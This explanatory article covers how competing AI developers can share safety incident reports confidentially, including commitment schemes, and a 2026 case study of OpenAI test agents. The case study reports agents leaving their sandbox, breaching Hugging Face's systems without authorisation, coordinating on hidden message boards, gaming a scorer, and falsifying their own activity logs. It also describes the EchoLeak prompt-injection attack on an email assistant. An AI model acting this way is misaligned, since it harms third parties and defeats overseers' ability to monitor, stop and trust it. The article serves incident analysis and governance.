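# Confidential sharing of safety incident data between competing AI developers

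## Incident data, capability secrets and how a commitment works

Confidential sharing of safety incident data is the exchange of failure records between companies that build competing AI systems, under rules that limit how much each company learns about the others. Aviation and medicine have long had formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses, but the practice is new among AI developers. An incident report is a record of a safety-relevant failure or near miss of an AI system, with its circumstances, cause and remedy. A capability secret is non-public information about what a developer's models can do, how the developer trains them or when it will release them. Sharing incident reports is difficult because explaining how an AI system failed also reveals something about how it works, so the same passage can contain both incident data and a capability secret.

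A cryptographic commitment eases part of this difficulty. It is a short value that a developer publishes now to fix a message without revealing it. When the developer later releases the message, anyone can check that it matches the commitment. A company can therefore write its report while the evidence is fresh, let rivals read it months later, and prove that it changed nothing in between.

### What an incident report contains

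Writers on AI governance disagree about which events should be reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that most policy-oriented ones, including the EU AI Act's, require actual harm, as the OECD's does. The choice of definition matters for sharing between rivals because, if no law requires a developer to report near misses, other companies can learn from them only if the developer volunteers the information. Near misses are useful to share because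 they reveal failures before anyone is harmed.

Sidhu and colleagues also drew up a report template. The reporter enters the dates on which the incident began, was discovered and ended, and marks each as known, estimated or unknown. Other fields cover the model's name and version, its intended use and its actual use at the time, its degree of autonomy, its connections to outside tools, and any known safeguards. The template also covers the people affected, the type of harm and the suspected causes. The field for the model's type and architecture is optional. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria.

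Much of this information would be of little use to a competitor, since users often already know which product failed and when. Finding the cause requires more sensitive evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs when the failed system is an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a programming environment. The list includes activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. The logs include the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it generates before it acts, which can help investigators examine every type of cause in the paper's framework. The documentation covers architecture, training methods and data, and includes change logs showing what went into each new version. Because some of this would be valuable to a rival, Ezell and colleagues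 recommend that the report contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system and links to public documentation, while the developer keeps the sensitive remainder and shows it to investigators on request.

Ezell and colleagues' case study of EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, shows the limits of relying on public information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public advisories described what had happened. Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public record that the software around the model had filtered neither the hostile input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had told them apart and complied anyway. That distinction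 matters to another company with an email assistant because the first fault calls for better detection and the second for different training.

OpenAI, by contrast, did explain one of its incidents. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. That explanation is a useful warning for anyone who trains a chatbot, but it also discloses something about how OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI could not have removed that information without losing the warning.

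Incidents involving agents require even longer records. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They propose adding changes to the agent's memory, the tools it used and those it could have used, the person or agent that delegated the task, and the messages between agents working together. They distinguish the evidence a developer must log to reconstruct an incident from the information it discloses, and they treat where to draw the boundary as an unsolved research problem.

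### Why rivals would benefit and why the owner hesitates

Competing developers train broadly similar models and connect them to the same kinds of tools, so a failure at one company is often a warning to the rest. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects incident sharing to help companies learn faster and avoid one another's mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes each developer as having detailed logs of its own failures but no view across the field. The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. Pustozerova and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell whether an incident at one system generalises to others. Until that is answered, a developer cannot know how useful a rival's report will be before reading it.

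The risks to a developer that shares incident data are clearer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes four concerns. Competitors could obtain and exploit model descriptions and incident logs. News of a failure could damage the developer's reputation. It could also expose the developer to lawsuits, and Kolt and colleagues note that a company required to disclose its safety test results may prefer to test less. Finally, a developer may fear that it will bear all these risks while its competitors don't share. Felstead adds the fear that antitrust authorities will be suspicious of any exchange of information between rivals.

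The fourth worry would remain even if everyone agreed that sharing was good for the industry. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, observed that the downsides of sharing an incident fall on the company that shares it, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, call this a classic collective action problem. For example, suppose that n developers hold one report each. A developer gains b from reading each rival's report and loses c in reputation, legal exposure and leaked secrets from sharing its own. If all of them share, each gains (n − 1)b − c. With five developers, b = 1 and c = 2, each gains 2. But a developer that reads the other four reports and withholds its own gains 4, and one that shares alone ends at −2. Whatever the others do, a developer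 is better off by c if it withholds. If all five reason this way, nobody shares and each ends with 0 instead of 2.

Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule: only developers that contribute information receive any. A developer that withholds then gets nothing instead of 4, and when the others take part, a developer does better by contributing as long as (n − 1)b exceeds c. But a developer can submit something trivial and still receive the others' serious reports, so someone has to be able to tell real contributions from empty ones.

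The other option is to change c itself. Kolt and colleagues would send details of architecture, training methods, computing power and data to governments only, and let other developers see the hazardous use that occurred and what was done about it. They concede that the categories overlap, because a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions is both a safety measure and a capability. They would also remove the developer's name from damaging reports, though they warn that readers may infer it from the evaluations described. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by contrast, calls anonymisation and aggregation an "eminently solvable" engineering problem. That may be right for the many businesses that only deploy AI agents, but it is less convincing for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, because each of their reports has only a few possible sources.

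Pustozerova and colleagues point out that aggregation has its own weakness. A participant that knows the rules of release can file made-up reports and use them to isolate a competitor's real one. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. If a clearing house publishes monthly figures once it has five reports, a developer can file four and wait for a rival to file the fifth. It can then subtract its own entries from the published figures to find the rival's incident, category by category. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, nonetheless lists anonymisation, aggregation and access control as ways for organisations to share incidents without exposing proprietary model information, and these methods do reduce what a developer gives up by sharing in many situations.

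All of these measures control who reads a report and how much of it they see. They do little for a developer that is willing to show the whole report later, perhaps after it has fixed the flaw or a rival has produced a matching report, but wants others to believe that it wrote the text in March and hasn't changed it since. Pustozerova and colleagues ask that incident reports be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect any alteration. A commitment makes a report tamper-evident even before anyone is allowed to read it.

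### Commit, open, verify

A commitment scheme rests on public parameters that everyone knows and on three procedures:

- Commit takes a message m and a random value r, the nonce, and computes a commitment C = Commit(m, r). The committer publishes C and keeps m and r to itself.
- Open is the later release of m and r.
- Verify takes C, m and r and returns "accept" or "reject". In the usual schemes the verifier recomputes Commit(m, r) and checks that the result equals C.

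A commitment scheme must always accept an honest opening. It also needs two security properties, one that protects the committer and one that protects everyone else.

Hiding means that an observer can learn nothing useful about m from C. Cryptographers define it by a game. An adversary chooses two messages, m0 and m1. A challenger picks one by a fair coin toss, commits to it with a fresh nonce and gives C to the adversary, who guesses which message is inside. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the distance between its probability of success and 1/2. A scheme is perfectly hiding if the advantage is zero for every adversary, however much computing power it has. It is computationally hiding if the advantage is negligible for every adversary with realistic resources. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security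 parameter grows. The security parameter is the number of bits that sets the size of the nonces and other values.

The definition lets the adversary pick the messages, which suits incident reports well. A rival may already have narrowed the cause of an incident down to two explanations, a fault in the model or a fault in the user's settings, and even then the commitment must not help the rival work out which is correct.

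Binding means that the committer cannot open one commitment to two different messages. The adversary here is the committer, who tries to produce a value C with two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), where m and m′ differ and both openings pass verification. The scheme is perfectly binding if no such pair exists. It is computationally binding if such pairs exist but an adversary with realistic resources has only a negligible chance of finding one.

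No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose a scheme is perfectly hiding and a committer can produce the commitment C from a message m. Every other message m′ must then produce C with exactly the same probability as m does. That probability is above zero, so there must be some nonce r′ with Commit(m′, r′) = C. An ordinary committer may never find this second opening, but one with unlimited computing power would, so the scheme is not perfectly binding. Conversely, if every commitment has only one possible message, an observer with unlimited computing power can find the secret by trying all messages and nonces until a pair fits.

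A designer has to choose which side to protect against unlimited computation. A rival can store a commitment from the public record and attack it with the computers available twenty years later, so hiding has to last as long as the secret is valuable, while binding has to last only until the commitment is opened. This favors perfect hiding for a developer with long-lived secrets, but its rivals may disagree because they worry about a forged opening.

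### A hash with a nonce

The simplest construction uses a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits. To commit to a report, a developer appends a random 256-bit nonce and publishes the hash of the whole:

C = H(m ‖ r)

where ‖ means that the two strings stand end to end. To open, the developer releases m and r, and anyone can hash them again.

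The commitment is binding because the hash is collision resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The nonce has a fixed length, so the combined string splits into message and nonce in only one way. Opening the same C to two different messages would therefore require two different inputs with the same hash, which is a collision. The generic attack on a 256-bit hash needs about 2^128 trials to find a collision, far more than any existing computer can perform.

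Hiding needs a further assumption, because a collision-resistant function could still leak part of its input. The usual analysis treats H as returning an independent random string for every new input. Under that idealisation, C is of no use to an observer who has not hashed the exact combination of m and r. An observer who already suspects the right message must still find the nonce, and a billion attempts a second for a century would have less than a 1 in 10^58 chance of succeeding. Both properties of the hash construction hold only against parties with limited computing power, which is enough for most practical purposes.

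The nonce carries all of this weight. Without it the developer would publish H(m), and a rival could simply hash every report the developer might have written and look for a match. Consider a record with four fields: 20 incident types, 12 models, 365 dates and 5 severities. The number of possible records is

20 × 12 × 365 × 5 = 438,000.

A single modern graphics card can test more than a billion hashes a second, so a rival could hash all 438,000 possible records in less than 0.44 milliseconds. A match is practically conclusive, because a wrong record is extremely unlikely to have the same 256-bit hash. This works even though the hash function is still hard to invert, because the rival only computes it forwards.

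A report with more fields can still be guessed from its hash. The template of Sidhu and colleagues has eight boxes for types of harm and nine for suspected causes, and a reporter may tick any number of each. These boxes multiply the number of possible reports by 2^17, to about 57 billion, which the same machine can check in under a minute. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend using coarse categories and no narrative text, so that each category contains many reports and none identifies its author. That is sound advice for reports that others will read, but it makes a bare hash easiest to guess. Free text is harder to guess, though a rival that has seen a leaked draft or knows the company's standard phrases has fewer possibilities to try.

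With a 128-bit nonce, the rival must try every nonce for every record, and at a billion trials a second the full search takes about 5 × 10^27 years. With a 32-bit nonce, it would take only about 22 days, or half an hour with a thousand machines. The developer must also draw the nonce from a good source of randomness, keep it secret until the opening, and use a new one for each commitment. If two commitments share a nonce, opening one exposes the other to the guessing attack. A developer that loses the nonce can no longer open the commitment, even if it still has the report.

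A company can commit to each field of a report separately, then later open the date and the harm while keeping the field on training closed. Each field then needs its own nonce, because otherwise someone could find a severity with five possible values in at most five guesses.

### The Pedersen commitment

The second construction, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, is perfectly hiding. It works in a group of prime order q, which here means a set of q elements that one can multiply together. In this group, raising an element to a power is easy, but recovering the power from the result, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is believed to be very hard. The public parameters are two elements g and h, each of which generates the whole group. The committer must not know the number x for which h = g^x.

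To commit to a number m between 0 and q − 1, the committer draws r at random from the same range and publishes

C = g^m h^r.

If a report is too long to fit in this range, the developer can hash it and use the hash as m. Opening the commitment still means releasing m and r.

The proof of hiding takes a few lines. Because r is uniformly random, h^r is a uniformly random element of the group, and multiplying it by g^m leaves it uniformly random. The distribution of C is the same for every message. Put differently, since C = g^(m + xr), any other message m′ fits the same C with exactly one nonce,

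r′ = r + (m − m′)/x (mod q),

where "mod q" means that the arithmetic wraps around at q. The guessing attack has nothing to work with. A rival can go through all 438,000 records and will find that each of them is consistent with C, for a suitable nonce.

Binding rests on the same equation, read in the other direction. A committer that produced two openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) could compute

x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) (mod q),

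and would have solved the discrete logarithm problem. As long as that problem is hard, nobody can open a commitment in two ways.

For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group of order 11. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and suppose a developer commits to incident type 4 with nonce 7. Modulo 23, 2^4 is 16 and 3^7 is 2, so C = 16 × 2 = 32, which reduces to 9. Incident type 7 with nonce 8 gives the same result, because 2^7 is 13, 3^8 is 6, and their product, 78, also reduces to 9. An observer who sees 9 cannot tell which of the two types the developer committed to. However, the developer could cheat in a group this small, and anyone who has both openings can calculate the hidden exponent x, for which 2^x is 3 modulo 23. Here x = (4 − 7)/(8 − 7) = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 is 3 modulo 23. In the elliptic-curve groups that practitioners use, the order q is around 2^256, and the best known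 general method for finding x on a conventional computer takes about 2^128 steps.

A committer that chose h by picking x first could open every commitment to any message. Participants avoid this by deriving h from a public phrase with a hash function, so that nobody learns x. A more distant concern is that a sufficiently large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms and so forge openings. It could not reveal the content of old Pedersen commitments, because their hiding does not depend on any problem being hard to compute.

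Pedersen commitments, unlike hashes, can also be used to add hidden numbers. The product of two commitments, g^m1 h^r1 and g^m2 h^r2, is a commitment to m1 + m2 with nonce r1 + r2. If three developers commit to their numbers of incidents in a quarter, anyone can multiply the three values, and the developers can open the product to show the total while the individual figures stay hidden. They would still need a way to add up their numbers and nonces without showing them to one another, which a commitment scheme alone does not provide. For a single written report, a hash is simpler and harder to get wrong. Pedersen's method is worth the added complexity when the hiding must be unconditional or the parties want to do arithmetic on hidden numbers.

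### Four things a commitment does not supply

Binding prevents a developer from substituting a different report after committing to one, but the original report may be false. A developer that blames a user for a fault in its own model can commit to that account and open it a year later, and the commitment will still pass verification. Kolt and colleagues count misreporting, deliberate or careless, among the main obstacles to any reporting scheme, and Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may alter the logs from which its operator writes the report. Committing soon after an incident leaves less time for tampering, but any errors or alterations already in the report will remain there.

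A set of commitments also does not show that the record is complete. Brundage and colleagues remarked that regular sharing can show that a company finds and acknowledges incidents, but that proving completeness would need additional mechanisms. Six years later, Pustozerova and colleagues still class the completeness of incident reports as an open problem. This gap is serious for a reciprocity rule, because a company can commit to its three mildest incidents and omit a more serious fourth. A company can also make too many commitments. If it commits on the same day to one report that blames the model and another that blames the user, it can later open whichever suits it, even though each commitment is binding. If the company must enter every commitment in a public ledger, outsiders can at least count the ones it never opened.

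Nothing in the mathematics forces a developer to open its commitment. A developer that has second thoughts can refuse, or claim to have lost the nonce, and if the scheme hides the report well, nobody can extract it by force. The pressure to open has to come from a contract, a law, a third party that holds a copy, or money. Kolt and colleagues suggest a sort of bond, which developers pay on joining and get back in instalments for participating in good faith. When two rivals have agreed to exchange reports, the order of opening is also a problem, because the one that opens first reveals its report before seeing the other's.

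Finally, hiding conceals the message but not the commitment's existence, publisher or date, or how many commitments came before it. A fixed-size hash also conceals the report's length until the opening. But if a developer commits only when something has gone wrong, each commitment reveals that an incident has occurred, and rivals can easily guess what one published the morning after a visible outage is about. The developer could instead publish a commitment every Friday, to a report in some weeks and to random filler in the others, so that rivals learn nothing from the dates. Rivals would then need some assurance that any commitment left permanently unopened was really filler.

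## What the agent incidents of 2026 revealed to rival developers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it succeeded. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found one another and reached the internet.

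OpenAI and the outside investigators it invited have since published well over 100 pages about the incident. Notes mark several places where OpenAI removed material to protect its intellectual property. The record is detailed enough to compare what other developers needed to know with what OpenAI revealed.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system that had entered through the data-processing pipeline, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters. The company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model drove them, but it could still advise users to replace their access tokens. It also warned other defenders that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs, so it had used an open-weight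 model on its own machines. As the victim, Hugging Face held none of OpenAI's capability secrets and could publish freely, although its count of more than 17,000 recorded events gave outsiders a first idea of what the unknown attacker could do.

OpenAI discovered its own part four days later. According to its technical report, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents misbehaving inside the company's systems, and the next day the team found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account in its evidence. Connecting the two incidents depended on exact strings that appeared in both companies'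 records, because general descriptions would hardly have been enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, and "an even more capable pre-release model", but did not explain how the two had worked together. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*, Forlini (2026) reported that John Schulman, chief scientist of the rival developer Thinking Machines, had asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had been aware of the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted away from its values. His questions were about how the agents reasoned and coordinated, but a full transcript could also help a competitor learn how OpenAI had built them.

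The full accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the longer technical report. The evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research released a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers wrote after six days on OpenAI's premises.

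OpenAI admitted its involvement one day after making the connection and published its full account 37 days after making it. But in late May, three months before the public heard about it, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) led with those missed signals. Anthropic and Google had similar gaps between event and disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered events going back to April, and Google confirmed in September a test from May.

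Readers cannot tell from these gaps how long each company had known, so they need the date of detection as well as the date of the event. A developer that publishes in late July about an April event has been prompt if it discovered the event that week, but not if it had known since April. OpenAI's technical report gives both dates, which is somewhat embarrassing for the company but reveals almost nothing about its models.

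### The model and its training

METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol, trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and never intended for release. Another developer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know what OpenAI trained the internal model to do, rather than its size, because a company with the same aims may get the same behaviour. It also needs to know that a released model took part, or it could dismiss the incident as a quirk of one prototype.

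Disclosing a model's size can still help a competitor. OpenAI described the model as more capable than Sol in July and similar to it in scale in August. A rival could infer that the improvement came from better training rather than a bigger model, which would help it decide how to use its computing power. The inference is uncertain, because "scale" could refer to the number of parameters or to the computation used in training, and the model may have been stronger only at some tasks.

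The July wording also led people to wrong conclusions. The blog post *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (Notes by Lex, 2026) guessed that the pre-release model was "maybe GPT 6". On 28 July OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This correction also ruled out a candidate for anyone trying to work out OpenAI's release plans. The technical report later disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had been active inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A rival could infer from this that the Astra family had reached security testing by mid-July.

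In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach followed these revisions and did not count them as failures. In his view, changing a claim silently would be a failure, whereas a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew at each point.

The cause in training is harder to share without revealing confidential details of how the model was trained. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more frequent, which OpenAI believes began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together through an approved tool. That finding is probably the most useful to other developers, because many of them want agents that can delegate. METR noted reports of improvised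 message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

As with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI could not have given this warning without revealing something about its training. It could still leave out details, and it removed from METR's report some of the context about how it had trained and used the model.

### The number of agents and the length of their runs

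OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board.

The share of agents involved matters more to a safety team than their number. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the least that "tens of thousands" can reasonably mean, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. A reviewer who read 20 transcripts at random would then have had a 29% chance of seeing none from the board, and that chance would be higher if OpenAI launched more agents. Spot checks are a poor way to catch behaviour that starts in so few agents and spreads within hours.

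A competitor would be more interested in the totals. Tens of thousands of agents ran, many of them for several days, which is enough to estimate roughly how much computing power OpenAI uses for testing. OpenAI evidently considered the more detailed numbers sensitive, because it had METR remove some of them.

One of the removals was in the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others. The agent had chosen the name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task, and METR prints it as "PHASEONE[big]", with the second part replaced for intellectual property reasons. The agent told others that it had a much larger remaining budget, so a rival could infer that the missing part was the size of that budget. A redaction tool that only cleared the fields marked as confidential would probably have missed that part of the name.

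OpenAI disclosed that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and that some had much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Another developer can respond to the first finding by monitoring its longest runs most closely. The second suggests to rivals that OpenAI's models can do more internally than customers see, although the published chart does not show how much more.

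### Monitoring coverage

OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked models' reasoning traces for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI acknowledged that they had not been running on these evaluations. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using the behaviour it found in this incident. The estimate also doesn't show how well they would catch new kinds of misconduct.

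People also had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When a related outage prompted a larger response on 5 July, the leaders in charge were unaware of the board or its significance. Testing resumed two days later.

Any developer can check whether it has the same gaps, such as tests that no monitor covers or early warnings that never reach the people who can stop a run. A rival learns little about OpenAI's models from these facts, though it could infer that their reasoning is still readable enough for monitoring to work. Disclosure mainly harms OpenAI's reputation and, possibly, its legal position. Security is a better reason to delay publication, because an attacker could use a description of unmonitored systems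 until the company fixes them.

### Test design

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with hopeless tasks rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given them no safe way to report that a task was broken.

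A rival can also use the figures to estimate the limit of what OpenAI's models could do. If 198 tasks had never been solved, the models had solved the other 700, or 78%, at least once. The figures don't show which model solved them or how many attempts it took.

A rival could also compare this with an estimate from ExploitGym's creators, cited by METR, that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Thirty percent of 898 is about 269. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models must have returned correct flags for at least 71 tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. That is plausible, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, not how the agent had obtained it. A rival could infer that some of OpenAI's internal scores on the test were too high, and would have reason to check its own.

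The accounts differ on why the agents went to Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said they wanted the test solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported the same. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the flag for their task but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. In its August post OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but it agreed that beliefs about the scorer had kept many agents going. The difference affects what other developers should fix. If the agents wanted answers, developers should store answer keys more securely. If they wanted to fool a scorer they had misunderstood, it would help more to remove impossible tasks and reward an honest "I can't do this".

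### The remedies

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning traces for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Other companies could copy both rules almost word for word.

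OpenAI also reported preliminary experiments with an inexpensive safety measure. When it ran the models with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. Developers often leave out such protections when measuring a model's maximum capabilities, so this result gives them a reason to test whether they could keep some of them.

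Other parts of the response revealed more about OpenAI's plans. The monitoring rule is stricter for models of Astra's class, which OpenAI said might have critical cyber capabilities. The company also disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. A competitor could infer from this that a future model would be late, and might speed up its own work or feel free to slow down. Governments and the public have good reasons to want to know about such a pause, but another developer doesn't need the information to avoid repeating the incident.

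### What OpenAI could have held back

Most of these leaks were avoidable. The table gives a more guarded version of each fact that another developer could still have learned from. The wording is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI may have had reasons to be more open, such as restoring trust.

| Fact | Published | Guarded version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal prototype comparable in scale to Sol; a related incident involved the Astra family | A research model trained for persistence and teamwork, plus a released model; no size, and no link to Astra until its release |
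| Training cause | Probing and serious unauthorised communication rose during training | The same, without details of the training runs |
| Number of agents | Tens of thousands launched, about 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | A small percentage found the board, and more than half of those joined the attack |
| Length of runs | Several days for many agents; budgets far above those in products | Likelihood of joining the board for each multiple of a standard budget |
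| Monitoring | No reasoning monitors on these tests; early alerts not acted on | The same, once the gaps are closed |
| Test design | 198 of 898 tasks never solved; 93% of the tasks on the board came from these | Unsolved tasks were a minority of the test but over nine-tenths of those on the board |
| Remedy | New monitoring and pause rules; largest training run on hold | The rules in full; the hold after it ends |

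Leaving out a company's name protects confidentiality less than leaving out a number, because other details can still identify the company. The technical report calls one affected company "Organization 1" but describes its service in enough detail that a knowledgeable reader could narrow it down to a few candidates. Kolt and colleagues warned that reports omitting the developer's name have the same weakness.

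Less detail also makes a report harder to check. METR estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from its data because their software environments had been reset. Its calculation gave 7.5%, but METR considered that too high and settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI had METR remove its reasons for the correction. The difference is too small to affect any lesson from the incident, but readers can't check whether the correction was justified.

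The investigation was set up to give readers some grounds for trusting its conclusions. OpenAI let the three researchers read about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted, and it could then remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. A rival developer therefore gets an outside opinion on material it cannot see.

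That opinion covers only the questions OpenAI agreed to, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that, when editing the report, it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but said it stood by its findings.

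The extra weeks also changed the findings. METR submitted a first draft on 1 August, when the roughly 285 transcripts it had contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It learned only after the third visit, in mid-August, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records, which it found in about 7% of the transcripts. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation can take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer that commits to an early report should therefore expect to add dated supplements, each with its own commitment, so that readers can see both what it first believed and what it learned later.

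## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and the antitrust question

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, so competitors could read it. A developer that wants competitors to learn from a failure without telling the public needs a private channel, and six large American companies already have one. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

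### What the members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share the likely attackers, their methods and technical traces of their activity.
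- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, it tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, including jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

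In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it planned a trial with frontier developers outside the Forum. The update does not give the number of exchanges or describe any flaw that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account that the sharing works.

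The Forum has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders don't know how long a recipient must keep information secret, which of its employees may see it, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. They also can't tell whether all six companies contribute information or a few supply most of it.

It is also unclear whether members are expected to share failures of their own models. The definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include them, since a model that attacks another company during a test has a flaw that compromises its safety. "Model autonomy" could cover the same event. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody trying to defeat a model's safeguards, not a model misbehaving unprompted. The February update mentions incident reporting as a related pathway that may emerge, and the Forum hopes to make its own practices compatible with it. The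 Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists a later paper whose title names information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separately. The Forum probably thinks its agreement may touch on incident reports but was not written for them.

Members have more reason to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it becomes adversarial when a company does it at industrial scale in violation of the provider's terms of service. Senator Adam Schiff's office reports in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* that Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a busy customer. An attacker can also spread its accounts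 over several providers, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Reporting such an attack is less embarrassing for a developer than admitting that its own agents attacked somebody, because the developer is the victim.

Press reports in April 2026 described an exchange between developers on distillation, but it appears to have been limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole's testimony that antitrust law had forced members to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The two accounts are compatible if the April exchange was about detection. If the companies were that careful about a common threat, they are likely to be even more careful about sharing reports on their own training.

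### Confidentiality that rests on a promise

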